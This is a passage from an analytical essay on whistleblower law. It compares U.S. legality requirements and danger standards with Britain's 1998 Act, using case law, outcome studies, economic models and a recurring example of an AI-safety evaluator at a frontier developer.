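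Courts can still end weak claims before trial under the broader tests. Goetz dismissed *Cueto* before the company had filed an answer. He also dismissed the part of Azhar's claim about discrimination against Muslim colleagues because it gave too few details. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a ruling that Boeing had won without a trial. The employee, Veto, relied on a declaration about colleagues' complaints of alleged drug use, but it was too vague to support a reasonable belief in a violation. The court also rejected Veto's claim under a separate California statute that protects good-faith complaints about unsafe working conditions. New York also deters baseless claims by letting courts order an employee who sues without any basis in law or fact to pay the employer's legal fees.

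Studies of outcomes do not suggest that weak claims often succeed, at least under legality requirements. Moberly collected every decision on a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim from the law's first three years, more than 700. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates such claims first, and administrative judges hear appeals. The Center for Public Integrity (2010), a nonprofit news organization, later published the department's totals up to June 2010. Modesitt studied 34 state court opinions from early 2012 that she found in a commercial database.

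| Source | Claims decided | Employee wins |
|---|---|---|
| Moberly, OSHA investigations | 361 | 13 (3.6%) |
| Moberly, appeals to administrative judges | 93 | 6 (6.5%) |
| Center for Public Integrity, Labor Department totals | 1,091 | 25 (2.3%) |
| Modesitt, state court opinions | 34 | 3 (9%) |

These figures leave out employees who settled, some of whom presumably did well. Modesitt's sample is also small, consists mostly of appeals and may not be representative, as she acknowledges.

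Moberly's data suggest that employees rarely won because most claims were rejected without anyone deciding whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected 66.7 percent of claims, and the judges 95.2 percent, because the employee had not followed a procedural rule or fell outside the statute's scope. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline. When judges did consider why the employer had acted, employees won 55.6 percent of the time, although very few cases got that far and they were probably stronger than average. Corporate defense lawyers gave the Center for Public Integrity a different explanation, that the employees' complaints were weak.

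Early dismissal is therefore efficient but not very accurate, because it removes both baseless complaints and ones like Coward's, in which the judges thought the safety concern was serious.

Modesitt found that the most common obstacle in state courts was proving the employer's motive. Motive was the deciding issue in 15 of the 34 cases she studied, and in 13 of those the trial court ruled against the employee without a trial. She thought the judges in six of those 13 cases had decided factual questions that belonged to a jury. In one, a Michigan medical clinic dismissed an employee soon after he raised concerns about its billing, citing his failure to take a psychiatric evaluation and a drug test. The appeals court did not mention his evidence that the clinic had demanded the tests as retaliation. Employees who reach a jury fare better. Modesitt cites an earlier study of California verdicts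 in which whistleblowers won 63 percent of the time.

None of these studies compares a danger standard with a legality requirement, so they cannot show how many more suits a danger standard would bring or how many of those would be weak. They do show that employers have strong defenses that don't depend on the legality requirement.

### New Jersey's test and the federal danger factors

New Jersey's whistleblower statute of 1986 takes a middle course, protecting an employee who objects to a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. The plaintiff in *Dzwonar v. McDevitt* (2003) had lost her job at a hotel and restaurant workers' union after arguing, among other things, that its leaders should read the minutes of their meetings to members. The state's Supreme Court held that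 an employee need not prove a violation, but that the trial judge must identify a law or public policy closely related to her complaint before a jury can consider it.

*Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014) shows how demanding this can be. A nurse at a nursing home reported what he considered a high rate of infections among residents, and the home dismissed him. In court, he relied on the American Nurses Association's code of ethics and the home's own documents. The court ruled against him because none of these set a standard for how a nursing home should control infections.

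Under New Jersey's test, the employee does not have to find the law before she speaks. Lawyers and a judge can look for it later, and the judge can dismiss the case if there is none, so the test keeps much of the practical benefit of a legal rule. But it requires an existing standard for judging the employer's conduct. It would give the evaluator little protection if no public authority had said how much testing a frontier model needs.

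The federal civil service has a way to assess danger without such a standard. Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was too small to keep people safe. On one busy parkway near Washington, she said, accidents had increased and two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A danger that would cause harm only in improbable circumstances does not qualify.

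In 2011, Chambers won her job back. Like Coward, she had complained about understaffing, which is usually a lawful decision about resources, but the statute that covered her protected reports of danger. Even under that standard, her reinstatement came more than six years after her dismissal.

Some danger standards set no such threshold. Maine's covers any condition or practice that would put someone's health or safety at risk, as Ali notes, and Britain's 1998 statute also does not require the danger to be substantial. An employee can more easily tell before she speaks whether these laws protect her, but they also cover a larger number of minor complaints.

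The evaluator would have a mixed case under the federal factors. Her company is about to release the model, so any harm could come soon, and a serious cyberattack could affect many people. Her case is weakest on likelihood, because the company didn't run the tests that would have measured it. A court that followed *Cueto* might call her concern speculative, and the company would then benefit from having tested too little. A court could avoid this by asking whether she had good technical grounds to think the untested capability might be dangerous, such as results from similar models or from the tests the company did run.

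## Managerial discretion and the employee as a source of information

Employers who dislike whistleblower suits usually want the freedom to decide who works for them, as well as clearer rules. Pomeroy ruled against Geary mainly to protect that freedom, but judges have seldom explained why managers need so much of it. In *Adler*, the Maryland court listed the employee's interest in her income, the employer's interest in dismissing people "whenever it would be beneficial to his business", and society's interest in its laws and policies. Ali objects that courts have no clear standard for weighing these interests, which lets them give too much weight to the employer's.

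### The economic case for dismissal at will

The best-known defense of the at-will rule is *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984), by the law professor Richard Epstein. He argued that we should judge the rule by its benefits when the two sides make their contract, not by how it looks once they are in a dispute. Both sides may have gained from the rule even if a particular dismissal under it seems harsh.

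One benefit is that either side can end the employment if the other behaves badly, without having to prove anything to a court. An employer that keeps adding duties without raising pay risks a resignation, and an employee who does too little risks dismissal.

Reputation also discourages arbitrary dismissals. A company that fires good people has to replace them, and their colleagues may start looking for other jobs. A Cato Institute defense of the rule similarly argues that profit-seeking employers only hurt themselves by dismissing productive workers. It adds that employers and workers are free to negotiate a different arrangement.

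The at-will rule also spares companies from monitoring staff closely enough to satisfy a judge. If a company had to defend every dismissal, it would spend time building files on its staff, and a court might still reach the wrong answer. Blades worried that this risk would lead companies to keep people they should let go. Morriss, in *Bad Data, Bad Economics, and Bad Policy*, argued that courts are the branch of government with the least capacity to collect and analyze data. This is a reason to distrust exceptions made by judges, but it has less force against a statute that legislators have studied.

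A team works better if its members can argue frankly and then accept a decision. If someone who loses an argument about safety can take it to a regulator, her colleagues may put less in writing and tell her less, which could make the product more dangerous. An employee who expects a bad review could also file a safety complaint first, so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. Opponents of SB 53 raised a version of this objection. The objection is stronger against a danger standard than against a legality requirement, because almost any complicated product has some hazard to complain about.

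Epstein's argument works best when employees understand the bargain they are making. Ali reports that many American workers believe they have more protection from arbitrary dismissal than they do, so they are unlikely to demand higher pay for going without it. Reputation is also a weak check if nobody outside the company learns why an employee left.

*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) studied employment and wages as state courts adopted different exceptions to the at-will rule. It found lower employment after courts began to enforce implied promises of job security, such as those in staff handbooks, but no robust effect on employment or wages from the public policy tort. This suggests that protecting whistleblowers need not destroy jobs. However, a state's employment figures would not reveal whether a company had kept a few poor performers or delayed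 a good product. Most states also kept the tort narrow, so a danger standard could do more economic harm.

### When outsiders bear the danger

Even if the at-will rule lets employers and employees reach bargains that are efficient for them, outsiders may bear the danger. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain a third-party effect. The Cato Institute's article asserted that critics of the at-will rule had never documented a substantial one. Stewart Schwab (1996), in *Wrongful Discharge Law and the Search for Third-Party Effects*, made such effects the center of the economic reply to Epstein. The usual reason for leaving contracts alone is that both sides agreed to them, which doesn't apply to outsiders.

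An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a company is about to release a product with a hidden defect:

- Delaying the release to fix the defect would cost the company $10 million.
- Releasing the product as it is would cause $40 million of harm to the public.
- The company expects to pay only $4 million of that in damages, because most victims will not be able to trace their injuries to the product.

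If nobody speaks up, the company is $6 million better off than if it had delayed, and the public is $36 million worse off, even after the damages. The net loss to society is $30 million.

Suppose one employee knows about the defect. The company could share part of its $6 million with her through higher pay, and both might prefer that she keep quiet. If she objects anyway, it may be cheaper to dismiss her. Epstein's checks do not help the public here, because the defect remains if she resigns, and the company's reputation suffers only if people find out.

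Employees at frontier developers often own part of the company, so they share in the gains from a release. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported data that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An employee paid this way may lose a great deal if the company dismisses her. But her equity also gives her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, so it does not always discourage her from reporting a danger.

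With the same figures, an internal warning may not be enough, because a company that gains $6 million by releasing the defective product has no financial reason to act on the warning. To delay the release, the warning would have to raise the company's expected damages above $10 million, perhaps by creating a record that managers knew of the defect, or reach someone outside the company who could force a delay.

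### How mistaken warnings change the result

Employees are sometimes wrong, and a fair comparison must include the cost of their mistakes. Suppose legal protection leads ten more employees to speak up, each at a company like the one above. Assume for now that every company responds by delaying its product. A correct warning prevents $40 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, for a net gain to society of $30 million, while a mistaken warning costs $10 million and prevents no harm.

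If four of the ten warnings are correct, society gains $60 million overall. If only two are correct, it loses $20 million. It breaks even when one warning in four is correct.

Companies do not have to delay a product every time someone complains, though. Suppose that each can first spend $1 million on a check that always reveals whether the defect is real, and that it delays only if it is. The results are then much better:

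| Correct warnings out of ten | Every company delays | Every company checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gain of $60 million | Gain of $110 million |
| 2 | Loss of $20 million | Gain of $50 million |
| 0 | Loss of $100 million | Loss of $10 million |

Let *p* be the share of warnings that are correct, *H* the harm that a correct warning prevents, *D* the cost of delay and *S* the cost of a check. Without checks, protection benefits society if *pH* > *D*. With reliable checks, it does if *p*(*H* − *D*) > *S*. In the second case, only about one warning in thirty needs to be correct.

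The same calculation can include the concerns about loyalty and poor performers. If each protected warning also cost the company $2 million through legal fees, damaged teamwork and keeping staff it would rather have dismissed, the break-even point would rise to one in ten.

The check in the frontier developer's case is the extra testing the evaluator wants. If $1 million of tests could settle whether the model would help cyberattackers, they would be worthwhile even if her concern was probably wrong. But if the tests cost nearly as much as a long delay and left the matter unresolved, her warning would need a much better chance of being right to justify them. The result also depends heavily on *H*, the size of the possible harm, which is one of the things people disagree about most in frontier AI.

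### Who finds corporate fraud

One argument for protecting employees is that they see hazards before regulators do. Ganz and Koch think this is especially true in AI, where the technology changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand it. They cite an estimate that in other industries, whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5 percent.

A study of large American companies gives a lower figure. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that looked frivolous, including those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read roughly 800 news items on each case to identify who first brought it to light.

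Employees did so in 17 percent of the cases, auditors in 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, in 7 percent. Other regulators and the media accounted for 13 percent each. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across the information in their ordinary work, whereas outsiders have to search for it.

They defined a whistleblower strictly. In the Enron case they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember. They also acknowledged that an employee might have secretly tipped off someone they recorded as the source, so 17 percent may be too low.

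Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) reported in an earlier draft that these rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous suits.

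By contrast, they found no evidence that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. This does not mean that job protection is useless, because employees rarely won under that law in the years Moberly studied. But it suggests that a right to sue may change little if employees doubt that it will work.

These results show that employees are an important source of information, but not how often they are right. The sample contains only frauds that came to light and led to substantial settlements or similar outcomes. It omits employees who raised false alarms and those whose correct warnings had no effect. *p* therefore cannot be estimated from this study.

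### Internal reports and company performance

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compared companies by how many reports employees made through internal systems, on subjects such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary of the published version by U4, an anti-corruption research center. If complaints mainly disrupted management, one might expect these companies to do worse. Stubben and Welch concluded that a high number of reports often reflects managers' efforts to deal with problems early.

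They also described executives who said their goal was to have no reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling its staff that the reporting system exists. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, which presents the professors' results, adds that companies with more active systems are typically older and more profitable.

These are correlations, and a well-run company may welcome complaints but avoid lawsuits for other reasons. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems and so benefits from the conclusion. Still, the results make it harder to argue that many internal complaints are a sign of disorder. They are less informative about external reports, which take control of the problem away from managers.

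### Protection from dismissal and workplace injuries

The best evidence that legal protection can prevent harm comes from a study of workplace injuries. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Daniel Schwab and Koval, 2022) relies on the fact that state courts adopted the public policy tort at different times. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The study compares changes in injury rates in states that adopted the tort with changes elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

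The researchers measured injuries mainly by the number of OSHA inspections that followed a serious accident, divided by each state's total employment. Employers had to report any accident that killed a worker or hospitalized at least three, and OSHA then had to inspect. The researchers also checked their results against separate records of workplace deaths.

Injury rates fell by 11 to 13 percent after a state adopted the tort, and the reduction lasted at least five years. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. Before adoption, injury rates in these states had not been trending differently from those in other states. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the tort's spread explains about 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

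Statutes had less consistent effects. In the simplest comparison, injuries fell by about 8 percent after a state passed a whistleblower statute, but the estimate was less stable when the researchers changed their method. Statutes protecting workers who claimed compensation for injuries had no detectable effect. Both kinds of statute worked better when employers faced larger penalties, which may be why the tort, which allows punitive damages, reduced injuries more.

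This is evidence of a substantial effect on people other than the employer and the dismissed worker, because the injured were often her colleagues. But the tort also protected workers who claimed compensation, as Frampton had, and the study cannot separate the effect of that protection from the effect of protecting whistleblowers. The study also does not compare a danger standard with a legality requirement. Most courts required employees to identify a law or an established public policy, so the study shows that employers respond to legal protection but does not show that they would respond in the same way to broader protection.

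### From familiar hazards to forecasts

Warnings about frontier AI can be harder to verify than reports of fraud or industrial hazards. A bookkeeper who discovers false accounts reports something that has already happened, and investigators can check the records. A factory worker who reports an unguarded machine can point to earlier injuries from similar machines. An evaluator who warns that an AI model could lead to an attack is partly making a forecast about a new technology. If the company delays the model and no attack occurs, nobody may ever learn whether she was right.

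Her position inside the company still gives her an advantage, because she knows which tests the company skipped, what the completed tests found and how much time managers allowed for them. An investigator could confirm these facts, just as one could confirm the bookkeeper's. Her claim that the untested model could help someone carry out a serious attack is much harder to check. The fraud studies give some reason to trust the facts she reports but very little reason to trust her forecasts.

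Ganz and Koch would protect a disclosure if a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe it in equivalent circumstances. But where experts disagree widely, reasonable people with similar expertise may reach opposite conclusions, and a court would have to protect many warnings that turn out to be wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily companies can check the warnings.

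### Whether autonomy supports the legality requirement

Epstein's arguments apply to reports of illegality as well as reports of danger. Leiser's call to the police about a drinking bartender brought in outside investigators, and that disrupts management more than a private complaint about an understaffed ward. An employee who wants to protect herself from a bad review can allege unpaid overtime as easily as an unsafe product. If managers' freedom were important enough to defeat every such claim, there would be little whistleblower law. Legislators who protect reports of illegality have already decided to limit that freedom in order to obtain useful information.

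A defender of the requirement can answer that no employer is entitled to break the law, so protecting someone who reports a crime takes away no legitimate choice, whereas deciding when to release a lawful product is a manager's job. This is a good answer when the report is accurate, but many statutes also protect reasonable mistakes, like the one Contreras made about the Equal Pay Act. California therefore already restricts how employers respond to complaints about lawful conduct when the employee reasonably thought it was unlawful.

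The requirement could also keep the number of protected complaints manageable. The existence of a law suggests that legislators thought the harm (*H* in the example) was greater than the cost of preventing it. But this is a rough guide, since a legality requirement can protect a report of a minor paperwork violation while excluding Coward's report about a psychiatric ward. A danger standard with a threshold, like New York's "substantial and specific" danger, filters reports more directly by the seriousness of the harm, though employers find it harder to apply.

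Employers have a stronger argument from managerial autonomy in some disputes over lawful danger than in most disputes over illegality. A wage complaint rarely affects what a company sells, whereas a safety warning may challenge its most important product. At a frontier developer, such disagreements may arise before every release. This is a reason to protect companies from constant external challenges to their ordinary decisions. But it does not explain why an employee's protection should depend on whether they can name a law, since a company can lose just as much control over a release because of an alleged violation.

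### Narrower ways to protect employers

Legislators can address many of these concerns without excluding reports of lawful danger. One option is to require employees to report internally first, as New York generally does for reports to public bodies. This gives managers a chance to do the easy check that made such a difference in the example. It also keeps mistaken warnings away from people who might overreact.

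The drawback is that the employer learns who is complaining before anyone outside knows about the problem. According to Dyck and colleagues, employees did not identify themselves in 45 percent of the fraud cases they revealed. A rigid rule could also leave employees who do not know it unprotected. Ali notes that some state statutes require employees to go to a supervisor first and others to the government first, so an employee who reports to the wrong one first can lose her protection.

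Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous internal channel that is independent of executives and the company's lawyers, preferably under the board's control. They would give the person who reports monthly updates and also let employees go directly to public authorities. A compromise would require employees to report internally first unless the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect retaliation or a cover-up. The evaluator had already told her manager before she went outside the company, so this rule would not have hurt her.

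A same-decision defense deals with the employee who uses a complaint to hide poor work. It lets the employer win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the version that Ganz and Koch favor, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". A company would have a good chance if it had recorded serious problems with her work before she complained, but not if it began collecting criticisms the following week.

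The choice of standard matters because a company that may dismiss people for almost any reason can often find a lawful explanation afterward. Estlund (1996), in *Wrongful Discharge Protections in an At-Will World*, argued that the at-will rule continues to undermine the protections that legislatures and courts have added to it. A high standard of proof makes after-the-fact explanations harder to establish, but it also makes honest dismissals harder to defend. Legislators who worry more about honest dismissals could let employers prove the defense on the ordinary standard.

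The defense is less useful when the company really objects to how the employee raised her concern. If managers lost confidence in the evaluator because she lied to colleagues or leaked unrelated files, they could have dismissed her for that alone. If they lost confidence only because she warned the authorities, accepting their explanation would defeat the purpose of protecting her.

Legislators could also fine employees who knowingly make false reports, or make them pay the employer's costs. A reasonable-belief test already denies protection to someone who invents a danger, since she does not believe her own report, but these penalties would be a stronger deterrent. However, employees may fear that the company will call an honest mistake a lie, so the penalties could silence more accurate warnings than false ones. Ganz and Koch would let successful employees recover their legal fees but would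 not make unsuccessful ones pay the employer's.

To limit that fear, a penalty should require proof that the employee knew her statement was false when she made it. The evaluator could face the penalty for claiming that the company had skipped a test she had watched it complete. She could face it for predicting an attack that never came only if the company proved that she had never believed the prediction.

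## Britain protects reports of danger without illegality, from 1998

British law can protect a worker who warns of a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* introduced this protection in both the public and private sectors. It also included some of the limits that employers want, such as a strong preference for internal reports. The Act has operated for more than 25 years, long enough to show whether courts can manage a standard based on danger.

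### The disasters behind the Act

On March 6, 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the request. In July 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform off Scotland killed 167 people. That December, a train collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people after loose wiring caused a signal to fail.

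Tony Wright, an MP who proposed a whistleblower bill in 1995, quoted the Piper Alpha inquiry's finding that workers did not want to risk their jobs by raising a safety issue that might embarrass management (Hansard, the official record of Parliament). In a Commons debate on 30 March 1999, a speaker said that people had known the wiring at Clapham was a risk to passengers, but that staff had been reluctant to speak out (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 March 1999*).

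Lord Borrie introduced the 1998 bill in the House of Lords. He said these reports and several financial scandals showed that staff had known of the risks but were "too scared to raise their concern" or had raised it in the wrong way or with the wrong person (Hansard, *HL Deb 11 May 1998*, 1998).

Fear explains the silence at Piper Alpha better than it explains the Zeebrugge disaster, where people had warned the company and managers did not act. A ban on retaliation does little when managers ignore a warning, unless the law also lets employees take it to someone with more power.

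Parliament had previously dealt with such problems one industry at a time. After Piper Alpha, for example, Baroness Turner successfully introduced a bill to protect offshore oil workers who reported unsafe practices. Guy Dehn of Public Concern at Work, a charity that advised whistleblowers and helped to design the 1998 Act, criticized this approach as "to legislate after the disaster" in The Independent's *Who'd protect a grass?*

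### What sponsors and ministers told employers

The Conservative government of the mid-1990s resisted a general law. Don Touhig, who sponsored a bill in 1996, argued in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 March 1996* (1996) that people who exposed serious malpractice had no legal protection against reprisals. The minister, John Taylor, replied that existing employment law was sufficient. In July he told the Commons that he was "fundamentally opposed" to the bill, as Hansard's *HC Deb 12 July 1996* (1996) records.

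The 1998 bill passed much more easily. The new Labour government backed it, as did the Confederation of British Industry, the Institute of Directors and the Trades Union Congress. Borrie presented it as a way to protect "the interests of responsible employers" as well as workers. He argued that employees who could not raise a concern safely might leak it to the press, whereas the bill would direct them to their employer first. Lord Haskel, speaking for the government, said the aim was to deal with problems early and without public exposure "except in extreme circumstances".

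Lord Fraser, speaking for the opposition, thought that a right to take concerns outside an organization on every occasion could destroy its cohesion, but he did not want to require workers to exhaust every internal remedy first. Pomeroy had a similar worry about Geary disrupting the chain of command, though Fraser wanted to regulate how workers raised warnings and still protect them.

Lord McCarthy doubted that most workers would feel able to approach management. Borrie's own example supported this doubt. Judy Jones, the deputy matron of a nursing home, suspected the manager of sexually abusing residents, but the owner was the manager's wife. Jones gathered evidence and went to the police, and the manager received a four-year prison sentence.

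Compensation was the hardest issue to settle. Ministers at first preferred to keep awards in line with existing employment law. In a letter quoted in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 April 1998* (1998), the Trades Union Congress reported "near-unanimous support across industry" for removing the cap on compensation. The government removed it the following year.

Borrie did not explain why the law should cover dangers that broke no rule. He listed danger to health, safety or the environment as a kind of malpractice, alongside fraud and price-fixing. As in New York, the record is therefore weak evidence that legislators weighed the arguments for requiring illegality and rejected them. But it shows that major employers' organizations could support a law that covered lawful dangers.

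### Section 43B and its separate category for danger

The 1998 Act works by adding sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43B defines a "qualifying disclosure" as information that, in the worker's reasonable belief, is made in the public interest and tends to show at least one of these:

- a criminal offense
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
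- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

Since April 2026 the list has also included sexual harassment.

Danger has its own category, so a worker who relies on it does not have to identify a crime or a legal duty. The category applies where someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", so the worker does not have to wait for an accident. *What someone can whistleblow about*, guidance from Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, confirms that a disclosure can concern something that is likely to happen.

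This category covers danger to even a single person, whereas judges applying New York's danger standard have disagreed about whether the danger must threaten the public at large. But a British worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, a test that Parliament added in 2013.

That addition was a response to *Parkins v. Sodexho* (2002). In that case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from the tribunals that decide job disputes, held that a breach of the worker's own employment contract could count as a failure to comply with a legal obligation. Employees could then turn private contract disputes into whistleblowing claims. This matters to the American debate because the loophole came from the category that depends on law, not from the danger category.

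In 2013, Parliament also stopped requiring good faith. A worker with a grudge can now win, although a tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to 25 percent if she acted in bad faith.

### Stricter conditions for wider disclosure

A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the worker makes it to a suitable recipient. Sections 43C to 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 set easy conditions for an internal report and harder ones for a report to the press. The main routes are these:

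| Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, while seeking legal advice | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have designated | A reasonable belief that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, such as the police or a journalist | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no aim of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have reported the matter already to her employer or a regulator, reasonably fear retaliation if she does, or reasonably fear a cover-up where no regulator is prescribed |
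| Anyone else, if the matter is exceptionally serious | The conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness, but no earlier report or fear of retaliation or a cover-up |

This structure addresses much of the employer-autonomy rationale without requiring that the reported conduct be illegal, because workers must meet stricter conditions for disclosures that are more likely to harm the company.

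The law's complexity is a drawback. McCarthy asked how an average worker could know that a matter was "exceptionally serious" rather than just serious. Workers can also use the route to a regulator only if ministers have designated a suitable one. *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a review for the government by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, reports that some whistleblowers and published sources pointed out that technology has no specific prescribed person. A technology worker whose concern falls outside every regulator's remit has to meet the same conditions to tell a public official as to go to the press.

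### Mistakes, facts and private interests

Babula, a college lecturer, learned from students that his predecessor had told Muslims in the class that he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Babula reported this to the college and then to the authorities, believing the remark might be a crime. His claim failed at first because the law at the time punished incitement to racial hatred but not to religious hatred. In *Babula v. Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal let the claim continue. As in Contreras's case in California, a reasonable mistake about the law did not defeat the claim. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect workers to know the criminal law in detail.

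In *Kilraine v. London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can contain information, but that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed wrongs. One of the education manager's complaints in that case, about "inappropriate behaviour" toward her, including repeated sidelining, did not meet this test. A nurse who tells a manager that the hospital is unsafe would probably fail it too, while one who says that staff left used needles on a ward yesterday would pass. The test therefore filters out vague complaints early, which defenders of a legality requirement cite as one of that requirement's benefits.

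*Chesterton Global v. Nurmohamed* (2017) concerned the public interest test. Nurmohamed, a manager at an estate agency, believed that the company was misstating its accounts by millions of pounds to reduce the commissions of about 100 senior managers. The Court of Appeal accepted that he could reasonably think his disclosure was in the public interest, even though his own pay was at stake. It told tribunals to consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important their interests are, what kind of wrongdoing it is and who is responsible. A report of serious danger to the public would normally pass the test easily.

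The tests still exclude some complaints. Rose (2026), in *All-staff email from disgruntled employee was not protected disclosure*, reports that a worker at a claims firm failed to gain protection for an all-staff email titled "Why I wasn't at the Christmas party".

### Whether a small chance of a catastrophe is "likely"

Section 43B covers a future danger only if it is "likely", which could exclude a warning about an improbable disaster. The main case on what "likely" means is *Kraus v. Penna* (2003). Kraus, a human resources consultant, had warned one of Penna's clients that its planned job cuts could breach employment law, and Penna ended his engagement. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the information had to tend to show, in Kraus's reasonable belief, that a breach was more probable than not, so a possibility or risk of one was not enough.

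*Kraus* was about the legal-obligation category, so it does not directly govern reports of danger. *Babula* overruled it on mistaken belief but left its reading of "likely" in place. A tribunal could apply that reading to danger, because the same word appears in both categories. However, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read "likely" as "could well happen" in a disability case, *SCA Packaging v. Boyle* (2009). That gives workers an argument for a lower threshold.

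Even if *Kraus* applies, only the danger has to be likely, and people can be in danger without being likely to suffer harm. Suppose an engineer reasonably believes that a chemical plant has a 2 percent chance each year of a leak that would kill thousands of people. The leak is unlikely, but the neighbors are arguably in danger already. Zeebrugge supports this reading. Ferries had sailed with their doors open before and arrived safely, so a disaster on any particular voyage may have been improbable, but Parliament can hardly have meant to exclude warnings like the ones the ferry company ignored.

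The engineer would have a harder case if she did not know whether the hazard existed. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a safety valve is defective, and her manager will not let her test it. She could argue that running the plant with an untested valve endangers people now. The company could reply that the valve is probably sound, in which case nobody is in danger. The evaluator at the frontier developer would face the same reply. People ordinarily call it dangerous to drive a car whose brakes may have failed, which favors the engineer, but the company could cite *Kraus*.

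Section 43B does not mention severity, so its danger category clearly covers a probable sprained ankle but may not cover an improbable disaster. The federal factors from the *Chambers* case handle this problem better because they include the seriousness of the harm.

### Claims and the government's review

Public Concern at Work counted fewer than 200 whistleblowing claims in the Act's first full year and more than 1,700 a decade later. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes another large increase in tribunal claims. Experts could not say whether the increase reflected better protection, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make it quicker to write a complaint.

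Paterson reports in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review* that about 4 percent of whistleblowing claims succeed at a tribunal, and that a claimant's legal costs can reach tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds. The success rate is close to the 3.6 percent that Moberly found for investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers only reports of suspected illegality. Both figures leave out settlements and come from very different systems, so they cannot show which standard lets in more weak claims. But they suggest that protecting reports of danger does not make whistleblowing cases easy to win.

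Grant Thornton's review gathered its evidence in late 2023 from 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups. Participants complained that terms in the law were vague, subjective or too narrow. The review's summary singles out "reasonable belief", "worker", "public interest", "whistleblower" and "protection". Most of these terms would cause similar trouble in a law that protected only reports of illegality.

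The review reached no conclusion on whether the law works. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence leaned toward bad experiences, since people whose employers fix a problem quietly are hard to find. They also tried using an AI model to extract information from more than six years of tribunal judgments, but the results were too inaccurate to use. Accurate results might have shown how often claimants relied on danger alone.

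Reports to regulators had increased since 2018, though the review warns that the data are unreliable. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96 percent of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons recorded. Regulators' experience with these disclosures is therefore concentrated in fields with established inspectors and many rules.

Protect, as Public Concern at Work is now called, reports that more than 70 percent of the people who contact its advice line say their employers have victimized them. In an open letter, Protect (2025) added that 40 percent of its callers in 2024 said their concerns had been ignored. People who need advice are not typical of everyone who speaks up. Still, the second figure suggests that concerns continue to be ignored, as they were at Zeebrugge, despite the Act.

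### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Kate Dearden, the employment minister, conceded in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025) that the law "may not be operating as effectively as intended". The Employment Rights Act 2025 changed it modestly, adding sexual harassment to the categories in section 43B. The *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* explains that workers previously had to fit such reports into one of the other categories.

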